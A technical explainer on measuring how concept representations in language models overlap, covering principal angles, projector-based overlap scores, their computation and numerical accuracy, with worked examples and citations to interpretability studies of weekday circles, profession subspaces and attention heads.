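# Comparing multi-dimensional concept representations: principal angles, subspace overlap, canonical correlation and centered kernel alignment

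## Concepts that need more than one direction

Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent. In a language model, text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a list of d numbers for every token, where d is usually in the hundreds or thousands. This list is the token's activation at that layer, and it gives the coordinates of a point in a d-dimensional activation space. Much of interpretability research involves finding where in this space a concept such as gender or the day of the week lies.

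Researchers commonly assume the linear representation hypothesis, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes as the view that an activation is an additive mixture of directions, each encoding one concept, and that a linear map can read out the value of any concept. If each concept is a direction, we can compare two concepts with one number, the cosine between their vectors. Some concepts occupy several dimensions, however, and comparing them requires other measures: principal angles between subspaces, overlap scores that summarise those angles, canonical correlation, and centered kernel alignment.

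### Directions, subspaces and projectors

A concept direction is a single vector in activation space that researchers use to represent a concept. The simplest way to get one is to average the activations of texts that contain the concept and subtract the average for texts that do not. A single direction is often enough for yes-or-no concepts. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusal, a model's tendency to decline requests, where one direction often suffices for steering (changing the model's output by altering its activations).

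The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0.

The span of a set of vectors is the set of all vectors you can get by adding multiples of them. In three dimensions, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) span the plane of all points whose third coordinate is zero. An orthonormal basis of that plane is a pair of perpendicular unit vectors that span it, such as e1 = (1, 0, 0) and e2 = (0, 1, 0). There are infinitely many such pairs, because rotating e1 and e2 together within the plane gives another one. By convention, the basis vectors are the columns of a matrix U, which has d rows and k columns for a k-dimensional subspace.

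The projector onto the subspace, P = UUᵀ, sends every vector to the nearest point of the subspace. For the plane above, it keeps the first two coordinates and sets the third to zero, so (3, 4, 12) becomes (3, 4, 0). The length drops from 13 to 5, and the ratio 5/13 = 0.38 is the cosine of the angle between the vector and the plane. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used this ratio, with a cut-off of 0.4, to pick out neurons whose output vector lies largely inside a given subspace.

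Finally, the singular value decomposition factors any matrix Y as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ has non-negative numbers, the singular values, on its diagonal. For example, if Y has the columns (3, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), its non-zero singular values are 5 and 1, and the matching columns of U are e1 and e2. The three columns of Y span only a plane, and most of their length lies along e1.

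Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, define a concept subspace as the span of a set of basis vectors. If an estimator produces a matrix Y whose columns span the subspace, decomposing Y gives an orthonormal basis U, and UUᵀ is the projector onto the subspace. Estimators can derive Y from different sources, such as class means or classifier weights, and the resulting subspaces can differ.

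### More classes than a line can hold

When gender is labeled with two classes, one vector connects the two class means. Naowarat and colleagues used BERT, a text-encoding language model, to turn short biographies into one vector each, with labels for two genders and 28 professions. The 28 class means for profession, however, can span up to 27 dimensions after subtracting their common average.

The means of 28 professions could all lie on a single line, but that would be an odd arrangement. Each profession would have at most two immediate neighbours, and nurse could not move closer to surgeon without also changing its distance from lawyer and every other profession. Three classes at equal distances from one another form an equilateral triangle, which needs a plane, and K such classes need K − 1 dimensions.

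Appapogu and colleagues compared single directions with subspaces on six concepts that take many values, including animals, countries and days of the week. They sampled points from a direction or subspace, moved the model's activation towards each sample, and had a second model grade the resulting text for relevance, fluency, adherence to the prompt and variety, on a combined scale from 0 to 2. For days of the week, a single mean-difference direction scored between 0.55 and 1.39 on four models. A subspace built from the differences between all pairs of class means scored between 1.71 and 1.81.

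Part of that gap comes from where the samples were centred rather than from the extra dimensions. Samples for the single direction were centred on the origin, while those for the subspace were centred on the concept's average activation. On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, a control that scattered samples in every direction around this average scored 1.39 overall, against 1.04 for the single direction and 1.59 for the subspace. The control did much worse on the other three models, so the directions matter there as well as the centre. A linear subspace always passes through the origin, so comparing two subspaces leaves out any difference between the centres of the two concepts.

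### Circles for days and months

Cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, do not fit on a line. Numbering the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday puts those two days as far apart as possible, though they are neighbours. On a circle, day number a has the coordinates (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7), and each day is equally far from the next. Both coordinates are necessary because Tuesday (a = 1) and Sunday (a = 6) have the same cosine, 0.62, and differ only in their sines, which are 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday.

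Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in language models. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting points along their principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. Days and months lay in order around circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component tracked intensity, which sets the radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Whether the weekday subspace has two dimensions or three is therefore partly a matter of choice.

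A cloud that fills a plane need not be one two-dimensional feature. Latitude and longitude fill a plane as well, but they are two separate quantities. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a short vector f to each input on which it is active, and they call it reducible if some rotation and shift splits f into parts a and b in either of these ways:

- a and b are statistically independent, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), as latitude and longitude roughly are;
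- the distribution is a mixture of non-overlapping pieces, in one of which b stays at zero while only a varies, as with a code for dog breeds that gives each breed an axis of its own.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into simpler features. If each of the 28 professions has its own axis, together they may well form a reducible feature that still takes up many dimensions. Measures that compare subspaces apply equally to an irreducible feature and to a set of simpler ones.

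Real data seldom meet these conditions exactly, so the study replaces them with two indices. The separability index is the lowest mutual information, in bits, between a and b over all rotations. A high value means that no rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band across the cloud, and a low value is evidence of irreducibility. GPT-2's weekday cloud had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.48, compared with 2.68 bits and 0.18 for a synthetic irreducible feature. The case for the weekdays therefore rests mainly on comparison with other clusters. When the study ranked 1,000 clusters on both indices, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

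The circle could still be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave models 49 weekday problems, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar problems about months. Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125 of them, Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143, and GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, although it also has circles. The researchers then intervened on the two larger models. At the token that names the day, they reduced the activation to its top five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the day's position on the circle. They replaced that position with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so that no second copy of the original day could interfere. Finally, they measured how far the model's scores shifted from the original answer towards the correct answer for the new day.

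In early layers this had almost the same effect as replacing the layer's entire activation at that token, and usually a larger effect than replacing only the five components. Placing the activation at a grid of radii and angles in Mistral 7B showed that the angle encodes the day of the week. The plane from the sparse autoencoder worked nearly as well, so the result did not depend on fitting a circle to these prompts.

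How the model gets from the circle to the answer is less clear. Feucht and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models above, and found the circles at the token that names the day or month. At the final token, where the answer forms, they could not reliably find a circle before layers 22 to 25. The model combines its two inputs earlier, at layer 18, into an ordinary sum. When they transplanted the relevant subspace from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the model output 14 (six plus eight, since August is the eighth month). Across month prompts, more than 60 percent of such transplants yielded the predicted sum or that sum plus 100. Later layers turn 14 into February. The interventions of Engels and colleagues acted on the token that names the day, so they remain good evidence that the circle holds the input, but they are weaker evidence that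 the model does its arithmetic by rotation.

Researchers also disagree about whether the model represents times between the days. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted the activation towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B along a smooth curve through the seven days, and its answers passed through the days in order, whereas a straight path made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours. But they steered at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered at layer 2 in *Spokes, not a Ring*, the output changed in steps, with little movement near each day and rapid change between days. Explicit clock times moved the activation by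 at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as far as a phrase like "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle, which seems the better reading of this evidence. The weekday plane is the same on either reading, because seven points on a circle span the same plane as the whole circle.

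Concepts other than days and months may also need more than one direction. Bhalla and colleagues found curved shapes for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. The colours lie on a bowl-like surface, with hue running around it. A subspace is flat, so it contains these shapes but does not specify them, and two quite different curves can lie in the same subspace.

### Why a single cosine fails

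The cosine between the first basis vectors of two planes can understate or overstate how much the planes overlap. The bases (e1, e2) and (e2, e1) span the same plane, yet the cosine between their first vectors is 0, the value for unrelated directions. The bases (e1, e2) and (e1, e3) share a first vector, so the cosine is 1, although the planes they span have only a line in common.

Averaging the absolute cosines over all pairs of basis vectors also gives a score that depends on the choice of basis. For (e1, e2) against (e2, e1), the four absolute cosines are 0, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. If the second basis is rotated by 45 degrees within the plane, all four become 0.71, so the mean rises to 0.71 even though both bases still span the same plane.

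If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, they have the same variance in every direction of their plane, so small amounts of noise determine which axis principal component analysis returns first. Two runs on different samples of text could recover the same weekday plane but return first components at any angle to each other. The projector UUᵀ does not depend on the choice of axes, because replacing U by UR, where R is any k by k rotation, gives URRᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ. Principal angles do not depend on it either, because they are defined by the closest pairs of directions across the two whole subspaces.

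### Activation space and sample space

Calling two representations of a concept "the same" can mean that they lie in the same place in activation space or that they have the same pattern of values over the same examples.

Running n texts through a model and stacking the activations gives a matrix with n rows and d columns. Each row represents one text as a point in activation space. Each column holds the values of one coordinate over all the texts, and is a point in the n-dimensional sample space, which has one axis per text. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) uses the columns. It defines a neuron as the vector of its outputs over a dataset, and a layer as the subspace that its neurons' vectors span.

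An example with four texts shows how the two meanings differ. If a model stores a concept along e1 at one layer, with the values (1, 1, −1, −1), and along e2 at a later layer, with the same four values, the cosine between the directions in activation space is 0 and the cosine between the lists of values in sample space is 1. If both layers instead use e1, but the later layer has the values (1, −1, 1, −1), the cosine is 1 in activation space and 0 in sample space, because the direction is the same but the values are uncorrelated.

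Comparing where two subspaces lie requires shared coordinates. Two estimates from one layer share coordinates, as do two layers of a transformer that add their results to the same running vector. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B both have 4,096 coordinates, but coordinate 17 in one is unrelated to coordinate 17 in the other, so the angle between their weekday planes is meaningless. Methods that work in sample space avoid this problem because they compare the values each model produces over the same inputs. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on one task from different random starting points. The individual neurons looked very different, but suitable linear combinations of them followed nearly identical curves over the data.

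A comparison in sample space depends on the examples, which must be the same texts in the same order for both representations. For example, latitude and longitude rise together over a list of towns on a coast that runs from south-west to north-east, so their values will correlate strongly even if the model stores them along perpendicular directions.

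## Principal angles between two subspaces

Two planes in activation space can share one direction and diverge in another, so a single angle does not fully describe their relative orientation. Principal angles describe it with one angle for each dimension of the smaller subspace. Two planes have two principal angles, and a plane and a line have one.

Zhu and Knyazev (2012), in *Angles between subspaces and their tangents*, credit Camille Jordan with introducing principal angles in 1875. Harold Hotelling arrived at the same angles in 1936 through canonical correlations, which are the cosines of these angles when the subspaces lie in sample space. The usual method for computing them comes from Björck and Golub's *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces* (1973).

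### The closest pair, then the next closest

Take two subspaces of dimensions p and q, with p at least as large as q. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any unit vector u in the first subspace and any unit vector v in the second. Let u₁ and v₁ be the closest pair. The second angle, θ₂, is the smallest angle between a unit vector of the first subspace that is perpendicular to u₁ and a unit vector of the second that is perpendicular to v₁. The search continues in this way, with each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones from its own subspace, and ends after q steps, when the smaller subspace has no directions left. In symbols,

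cos θₖ = max uᵀv, over unit vectors u and v with uᵀuⱼ = 0 and vᵀvⱼ = 0 for every j < k.

The vectors u₁, u₂, … and v₁, v₂, … are the principal vectors. The angles never decrease from one step to the next, because each step searches a smaller set than the last.

No principal angle exceeds 90 degrees, because a subspace that contains v also contains −v, so a vector that forms an obtuse angle can be replaced by its negative. A concept direction and its opposite therefore have a cosine similarity of −1 but a principal angle of 0. Ordinary cosine similarity is better when the sign matters, for instance when checking that two estimates of a refusal direction both point towards refusing.

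Björck and Golub note that the angles are unique but the principal vectors need not be. For example, if the two subspaces are the same plane, every unit vector in it is its own closest match, so any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane can serve as u₁ and u₂.

### Why the cosines are singular values

A single singular value decomposition gives the principal angles without the search over infinitely many vectors that the definition implies. Let the p columns of a matrix A be an orthonormal basis of the first subspace, let the q columns of B be an orthonormal basis of the second, and let M = AᵀB. Each entry of M is the dot product of a column of A and a column of B, which equals the cosine of the angle between them because both have unit length. The singular values of M are the cosines of the principal angles, for the following reasons.

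1. Every unit vector in the first subspace has the form u = Ay, where y is a list of p coefficients that itself has length 1. The lengths agree because the columns of A are orthonormal: ‖Ay‖² = yᵀAᵀAy = yᵀy. In the same way, every unit vector in the second subspace is v = Bz for some z of length 1.
2. The cosine between u and v is therefore uᵀv = yᵀAᵀBz = yᵀMz.
3. Decompose M as GCHᵀ, where G has orthonormal columns g₁, …, g_q, H has orthonormal columns h₁, …, h_q, and C has the singular values c₁ ≥ … ≥ c_q on its diagonal. Writing αᵢ for yᵀgᵢ and βᵢ for zᵀhᵢ gives yᵀMz = c₁α₁β₁ + … + c_qα_qβ_q. The lists α and β have length at most 1, so this sum cannot exceed c₁. It reaches c₁ when y = g₁ and z = h₁. Hence cos θ₁ = c₁, with principal vectors u₁ = Ag₁ and v₁ = Bh₁.
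4. For the second angle, u must be perpendicular to u₁, which means α₁ = 0, and v must be perpendicular to v₁, which means β₁ = 0. The first term of the sum vanishes, and the argument of step 3 now gives a maximum of c₂, at y = g₂ and z = h₂. Repeating the step yields the remaining angles.

The principal vectors are thus the columns of AG and BH. Their dot products form the matrix (AG)ᵀ(BH) = GᵀMH = C. Since C is diagonal, each principal vector is perpendicular to every principal vector of the other subspace except its partner. The relation between two subspaces of any dimension therefore reduces to q separate pairs of lines, each pair with its own angle.

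The principal angles don't depend on the choice of basis. Rotating the basis vectors within each subspace replaces A by AR and B by BS, where R and S are rotations, and M becomes RᵀMS, which has the same singular values as M. Rotating the whole activation space by a matrix Q also leaves the angles unchanged, because (QA)ᵀ(QB) = AᵀQᵀQB = AᵀB. Stretching some coordinates more than others does change the angles, because it changes which vectors are perpendicular.

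### Two planes with angles of 0 and 60 degrees

Suppose the first plane has the basis e1 and e2, and the second has the basis b1 = e1 and b2 = 0.5 e2 + 0.866 e3. The vector e1 lies in both planes, so the closest pair is e1 with itself and θ₁ = 0. The second pair must be perpendicular to e1, which leaves only the unit vectors ±e2 in the first plane and ±b2 in the second. The dot product of e2 and b2 is 0.5, so θ₂ = 60 degrees. The planes meet along the e1 axis at an angle of 60 degrees.

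The matrix M gives the same result. Its rows are (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), so its singular values are 1 and 0.5, whose arccosines are 0 and 60 degrees.

Now describe the first plane by another orthonormal basis, a1 = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a2 = (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The vector-by-vector cosines become:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| a2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

All four numbers have changed, and the closest two basis vectors are now 37 degrees apart, although the planes still share a line. The singular values are the same as before. The two columns of this table are perpendicular, so the singular values are the column lengths, √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1 and √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The decomposition also gives the shared line. The vector g₁ is (0.8, −0.6), so the line runs along 0.8 a1 − 0.6 a2 = (1, 0, 0), which is e1.

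### Shared directions

The number of zero angles equals the dimension of the intersection of the two subspaces. If all the angles are 90 degrees, the subspaces are orthogonal.

Two planes in three dimensions always share at least a line, so the first angle in the example had to be 0. In general, subspaces of dimensions p and q in a d-dimensional space share at least p + q − d dimensions when this number is positive. In four dimensions, two planes need not share any point except the origin. For example, the plane spanned by e1 and e2 and the plane spanned by 0.866 e1 + 0.5 e3 and 0.5 e2 + 0.866 e4 have principal angles of 30 and 60 degrees.

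Most subspaces in interpretability research are far too small for this to matter. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, used principal angles to compare attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens. In GPT-2 small, each head's weights span a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space, so two heads need not share any direction.

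Larger subspaces can be forced to overlap by their size alone. In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) wanted to fine-tune a model without disturbing its reasoning, so they looked for directions in which its activations are small when it reasons. They removed the principal directions that held 99 percent of the activations' squared length and kept the remaining subspace. To find out how many examples this takes, they used principal angles to compare estimates from smaller samples with an estimate from 4,096 examples. At the input to the attention weights in layer 0 of Qwen2.5-3B, the remaining subspace had 1,378 of 2,048 dimensions. Any two subspaces of that size share at least 708 dimensions, so more than half of their principal angles are zero whatever the data. In layer 30 the remaining subspace had only 393 dimensions,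 so two estimates need not overlap at all. A high similarity in layer 0 is therefore weaker evidence of a stable estimate than the same similarity in layer 30.

Comparing the subspaces' orthogonal complements avoids this problem. The orthogonal complement of a subspace is the set of all vectors perpendicular to it, and Zhu and Knyazev state that two subspaces have the same non-zero angles as their complements. In the example with the book, the complements are the line through e3 and the line through (0, 0.866, −0.5), and the angle between them is 60 degrees. In layer 0 of Qwen2.5-3B, comparing the 670 dimensions that the activations use would therefore give the same non-zero angles without the forced zeros.

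### Subspaces of different dimensions

Two subspaces of dimensions p and q, with q ≤ p, have q principal angles. If the smaller subspace lies inside the larger, all q angles are zero. For example, the line through e1 has a principal angle of 0 with the plane spanned by e1 and e2, and with any other subspace that contains e1.

When two subspaces differ in size, the principal angles do not describe the extra dimensions of the larger one. Comparing a 27-dimensional profession subspace with a single gender direction yields one angle, which does not describe the other 26 dimensions of the profession subspace. Adding dimensions to a subspace, even random ones, can only reduce its angle to a given direction or leave it unchanged. An angle between subspaces of unequal size is therefore hard to interpret without their dimensions, p and q.

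When one subspace is spanned by a single unit vector b, M is the column Aᵀb, and its only singular value is its length. This is also the length of the projection of b onto the other subspace, so the principal angle is the ordinary angle between b and its projection. For the vector (3, 4, 12) and the plane spanned by e1 and e2, the cosine is 5/13 and the angle is 67.4 degrees. The principal vector in the plane is the projection rescaled to length 1, (0.6, 0.8, 0).

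Björck and Golub point out that this case is a least-squares problem. The projection is the combination of basis vectors closest to b. The cosine is the length of the projection divided by the length of b, and the sine is the length of the error divided by the length of b, which is 12/13 here. If the second subspace is also a single direction, the cosine of the angle is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the two directions.

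### Subspaces with an offset

The activations for a concept rarely centre on the origin. For example, the points for the seven days of the week lie near a plane that passes through their mean. Such a plane is an affine subspace, which is the set of points c + w, where c is a fixed offset and w ranges over a linear subspace. Principal angles compare only the linear subspaces. In three dimensions, the horizontal planes at heights 0 and 5 have two principal angles of 0, just as identical planes do, although they share no points. The distance between them, 5, is a separate quantity. In general, this distance is the length of the component of the difference between the offsets that is perpendicular to both linear subspaces.

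Leaving the mean in the data does not solve the problem. Suppose one concept varies along e1 and another along e2, and both have their mean at 10 e3 because all activations in the layer share a large common component. If we subtract the means, the two concept directions are at 90 degrees. If we don't, the first concept's data span the plane of e1 and e3 and the second's span the plane of e2 and e3, so the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. The zero angle comes from the shared mean, not from how either concept varies.

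### Computing the angles

Starting from two matrices whose columns span the subspaces, such as sets of class means, the procedure has three steps.

1. Orthonormalise: find an orthonormal basis for each subspace, A and B, with a singular value decomposition or a similar method.
2. Multiply: compute M = AᵀB.
3. Decompose: compute the singular values of M and take their arccosines.

Skipping the first step gives meaningless results. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) span the first plane of the example, but multiplying them directly with b1 and b2 gives singular values of 1.46 and 0.34, and 1.46 cannot be a cosine because it is greater than 1.

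The first step must also determine how many dimensions each subspace has. Subtracting the common average from the 28 profession means should make the 28th singular value zero, but rounding errors usually make it slightly larger. A basis that keeps the corresponding direction includes an arbitrary extra dimension. Björck and Golub recommend a tolerance below which singular values count as zero. In the Python library SciPy, the *SVD decomposition functions* set this tolerance by default to the rounding precision times the larger dimension of the matrix, relative to the largest singular value. For double-precision data with 4,096 coordinates, that is about 10⁻¹². If a researcher subtracts the average in single precision and only then converts to double, the spurious singular value will be nearer 10⁻⁷, which exceeds the default, so the tolerance needs to be higher.

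### Small angles

The arccosine in step 3 is inaccurate for very small angles. Near zero, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so an angle of 10⁻⁸ radians lowers the cosine by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Double-precision numbers just below 1 are 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so the computer rounds the cosine to exactly 1 and the arccosine returns 0. The smallest non-zero angle the arccosine can return is about a millionth of a degree in double precision, 0.02 degrees in single precision, and 5 degrees in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which many language models run.

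The sine does not have this weakness, because sin θ is close to θ when θ is small. Björck and Golub obtain the sines from the matrix N = B − AM, whose columns are the basis vectors in B minus their projections onto the first subspace. Multiplying out gives NᵀN = I − MᵀM = H(I − C²)Hᵀ, so the singular values of N are √(1 − cᵢ²), the sines of the principal angles. In the example, nothing remains of b1 and 0.866 e3 remains of b2, so the singular values are 0.866 and 0, the sines of 60 and 0 degrees. B has to span the smaller subspace, since any extra dimensions would add angles that do not belong to the list.

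Björck and Golub tested both the cosine and sine methods on a computer with 27-bit precision. One test used two 13-dimensional subspaces that shared exactly one direction, so the smallest angle was zero. Its computed cosine was 0.99999991, which corresponds to 0.024 degrees. The computed sines were at most 0.00000005, or 0.000003 degrees.

Near 90 degrees, the sine is inaccurate and the cosine is accurate. Argentati and Knyazev, in *Principal Angles Between Subspaces in an A-Based Scalar Product*, found that the popular software of the time computed only cosines, and they combined the sine and cosine methods so that every angle is accurate. SciPy bases its function `subspace_angles` on their formula. It lists the angles from largest to smallest, the reverse of the order in the definition, and its first entry matches the single angle that the MATLAB and Octave versions return.

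SciPy's code switches between sine and cosine at 45 degrees, but it appears to apply this choice to the angles in the wrong order. It tests the cosines in order of increasing angle, then applies the results to angles listed in decreasing order. If one angle is near 0 and another is 80 degrees, the code computes the larger angle from the sine and the smaller one from the arccosine. In double precision the resulting error is about a millionth of a degree, which is harmless for concept subspaces.

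Errors in the data matter far more. Björck and Golub show that, to a first approximation, errors in the two starting matrices change any principal angle by at most √2(ε₁κ₁ + ε₂κ₂) radians, where ε is each matrix's relative error and κ is its condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. If both matrices have singular values of 5 and 1 and an error of 1 percent, the angles can be wrong by up to about 8 degrees. The weaker direction is more sensitive because an error equal to 1 percent of the larger singular value is 5 percent of the smaller one.

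## Reducing the angles to one overlap score

Two 64-dimensional subspaces have 64 principal angles, which is too many to inspect when a study compares thousands of pairs, so researchers usually reduce the angles to one number. They use several such summaries, sometimes under the same name, and two summaries can rank the same pairs of subspaces in opposite orders.

### The mean squared cosine

The overlap score is the mean squared cosine of the principal angles. It runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 for identical ones. The two planes that meet at 60 degrees have cosines of 1 and 0.5, so their score is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

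You can compute the score without finding the angles. In any matrix M, the squared singular values have the same total as the squared entries, and this total is the squared Frobenius norm, ‖M‖²_F. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases of two k-dimensional subspaces, then

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ)/k = ‖AᵀB‖²_F / k = tr(P_A P_B)/k,

where P_A = AAᵀ and P_B = BBᵀ are the projectors and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The last step holds because ‖AᵀB‖²_F = tr(BᵀAAᵀB), and moving Bᵀ from the front of the product to the end leaves the trace unchanged.

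The rotated basis of the first plane gave the vector-by-vector cosines 0.8, 0.3, −0.6 and 0.4. Their squares sum to 1.25, and half of that is again 0.625. Unlike a mean of absolute cosines, the score does not depend on the basis.

Geometrically, the score is the average share of squared length that a unit vector from one subspace keeps when we project it onto the other. In the example, e1 keeps all of its squared length and e2 keeps a quarter.

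Papers give this number different names. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of safety in image generators, calls it normalized projector overlap, while *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) calls it the overlap between two behaviours. Yamagiwa and colleagues use the sum of the squared cosines instead of the mean and call it the projection kernel. This sum ranges from 0 to k, and if both subspaces take their axes from one orthonormal set, it equals the number of axes they share.

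### Other summaries of the same angles

The alternatives give quite different values for the same two planes:

| Summary | Formula | Value for cosines 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared cosine | Σ cos²θᵢ / k | 0.625 |
| Mean cosine | Σ cos θᵢ / k | 0.75 |
| Mean angle | Σ θᵢ / k | 30° |
| Smallest angle | θ₁ | 0° |
| Largest angle | θₖ | 60° |
| Geodesic distance | √(Σ θᵢ²) | 1.05 radians |
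| Projector distance | ‖P_A − P_B‖_F / √2 = √(Σ sin²θᵢ) | 0.87 |

The mean cosine is the easiest to confuse with the overlap score. Feucht and colleagues used it to compare the subspaces that Llama-3.1-8B uses in different arithmetic tasks. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses it, under the name "overlap", to test whether a model stores answers in two languages within one subspace, even if it arranges the answers differently there. The mean cosine is never lower than the mean squared cosine, and the ratio between them is greatest when the subspaces are nearly orthogonal. If every cosine is 0.1, the mean cosine is 0.1 and the mean squared cosine is 0.01. Converting one into the other usually requires the individual angles.

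The smallest angle is zero if two subspaces share a direction and close to zero if they nearly do. It cannot serve as a distance, because different subspaces can share a direction. The largest angle is small exactly when every direction in one subspace lies close to the other. For subspaces of equal dimension, it is zero only if they are identical, and its sine is the furthest any unit vector's projection can move when we project onto one subspace instead of the other.

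The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path along which one subspace can rotate onto the other. It suits questions about movement, such as how far a concept subspace drifts during training.

When k is fixed, the projector distance contains the same information as the overlap score. Since sin²θ = 1 − cos²θ, its square is k × (1 − overlap), which is 2 × 0.375 = 0.75 in the example. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) reports both measures, along with the mean angle, and calls the projector distance the "projection distance". Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, call it the "chordal distance" and use "projection distance" for the sine of the largest angle. Both distances are 0.87 for the two planes above, but for planes at angles of 30 and 60 degrees, the chordal distance is 1 and the sine of the largest angle is 0.87.

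Ye and Lim also list distances based on the product of the cosines. A single right angle makes the product zero and the distance maximal, however well the other directions align. These distances are therefore a poor choice for concept subspaces of more than a few dimensions.

All of these summaries use only the principal angles. Ye and Lim show that any distance between two k-dimensional subspaces must be a function of their principal angles if it stays the same when we rotate the whole space. The full list of angles therefore determines every such distance.

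### Equal scores from different angles

Suppose two pairs of four-dimensional subspaces have the cosines (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both pairs have an overlap score of 0.25. The subspaces in the first pair share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal. An example is the span of e1 to e4 and the span of e1, e5, e6 and e7. The subspaces in the second pair share no direction, and every vector in one is 60 degrees from the other subspace.

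Suppose we remove the second subspace of each pair from the activations by subtracting each activation's projection onto it. In the first pair, this deletes e1 and leaves e2, e3 and e4 unchanged. In the second pair, every vector in the first subspace loses a quarter of its squared length.

Which pair is closer depends on which of the other summaries is used. The first pair is closer by smallest angle (0 degrees against 60). The second is closer by largest angle (60 degrees against 90), mean cosine (0.5 against 0.25) and geodesic distance (2.09 radians against 2.72).

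*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimated four-dimensional persona subspaces in four subject areas, including medicine and code, and found a mean overlap of 0.513 across the six pairs. A pair with this score could have two shared directions and two nearly orthogonal ones, or four principal angles of about 44 degrees. In the first case, the two areas would share part of their persona subspaces and differ in the rest. In the second, every direction would shift somewhat from one area to the other.

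An overlap score near 0 or 1 narrows down the principal angles, but less so when the subspaces have many dimensions. An overlap of 0.99 between four-dimensional subspaces means that no angle exceeds 12 degrees. Between 64-dimensional subspaces, the same score allows one angle as large as 53 degrees, because the squared cosines sum to 0.64 less than their maximum of 64, and a single angle can account for the whole difference. Likewise, an overlap of 0.01 between 64-dimensional subspaces allows one angle as small as 37 degrees.

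It is therefore best to report all the cosines when the score is intermediate or a single shared direction would matter. A handful of cosines fit in a sentence, and dozens fit in a small plot. A single score is enough for ranking many pairs of the same dimension, as long as the pairs that support a conclusion are examined more closely.

### When the dimensions differ

When two subspaces have different dimensions, the usual convention is to divide the sum of the squared cosines by the smaller dimension. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) defines overlap this way. The score is 1 whenever the smaller subspace lies inside the larger, even if the two are far from identical. For example, a gender direction that lay entirely inside a 27-dimensional profession subspace would score 1.

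Dividing by p instead gives 1/27 ≈ 0.04 for the same pair. Dividing by the smaller dimension tests whether one subspace contains the other, and dividing by the larger tests whether they are the same.

Ye and Lim give a geometric reason for using the q angles. They prove that the distance from the smaller subspace to the nearest q-dimensional subspace inside the larger equals the distance from the larger to the nearest p-dimensional subspace that contains the smaller. But this shared distance is not a true distance between subspaces. The lines through e1 and e2 are both at distance 0 from the plane of e1 and e2, yet they are perpendicular to each other. Ye and Lim fix this by counting each of the p − q missing angles as 90 degrees. For the overlap score, this has the same effect as dividing by p.

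Adding dimensions to the larger subspace never widens an angle, so it can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. For example, the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in a four-dimensional space has an overlap of 0.25 with the line through e1. Adding e2 to the subspace raises the overlap to 0.5, adding e3 raises it to 0.75, and adding e4 raises it to 1, although none of these axes is specially related to the direction.

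The score also tends to rise as both subspaces gain dimensions, because two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d. For example, two orthogonal 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space have an overlap of 0, but their orthogonal complements, which have 704 dimensions each and share 640 of them, have an overlap of 0.91. Scores are comparable only between pairs with the same dimensions, or after a correction for chance.

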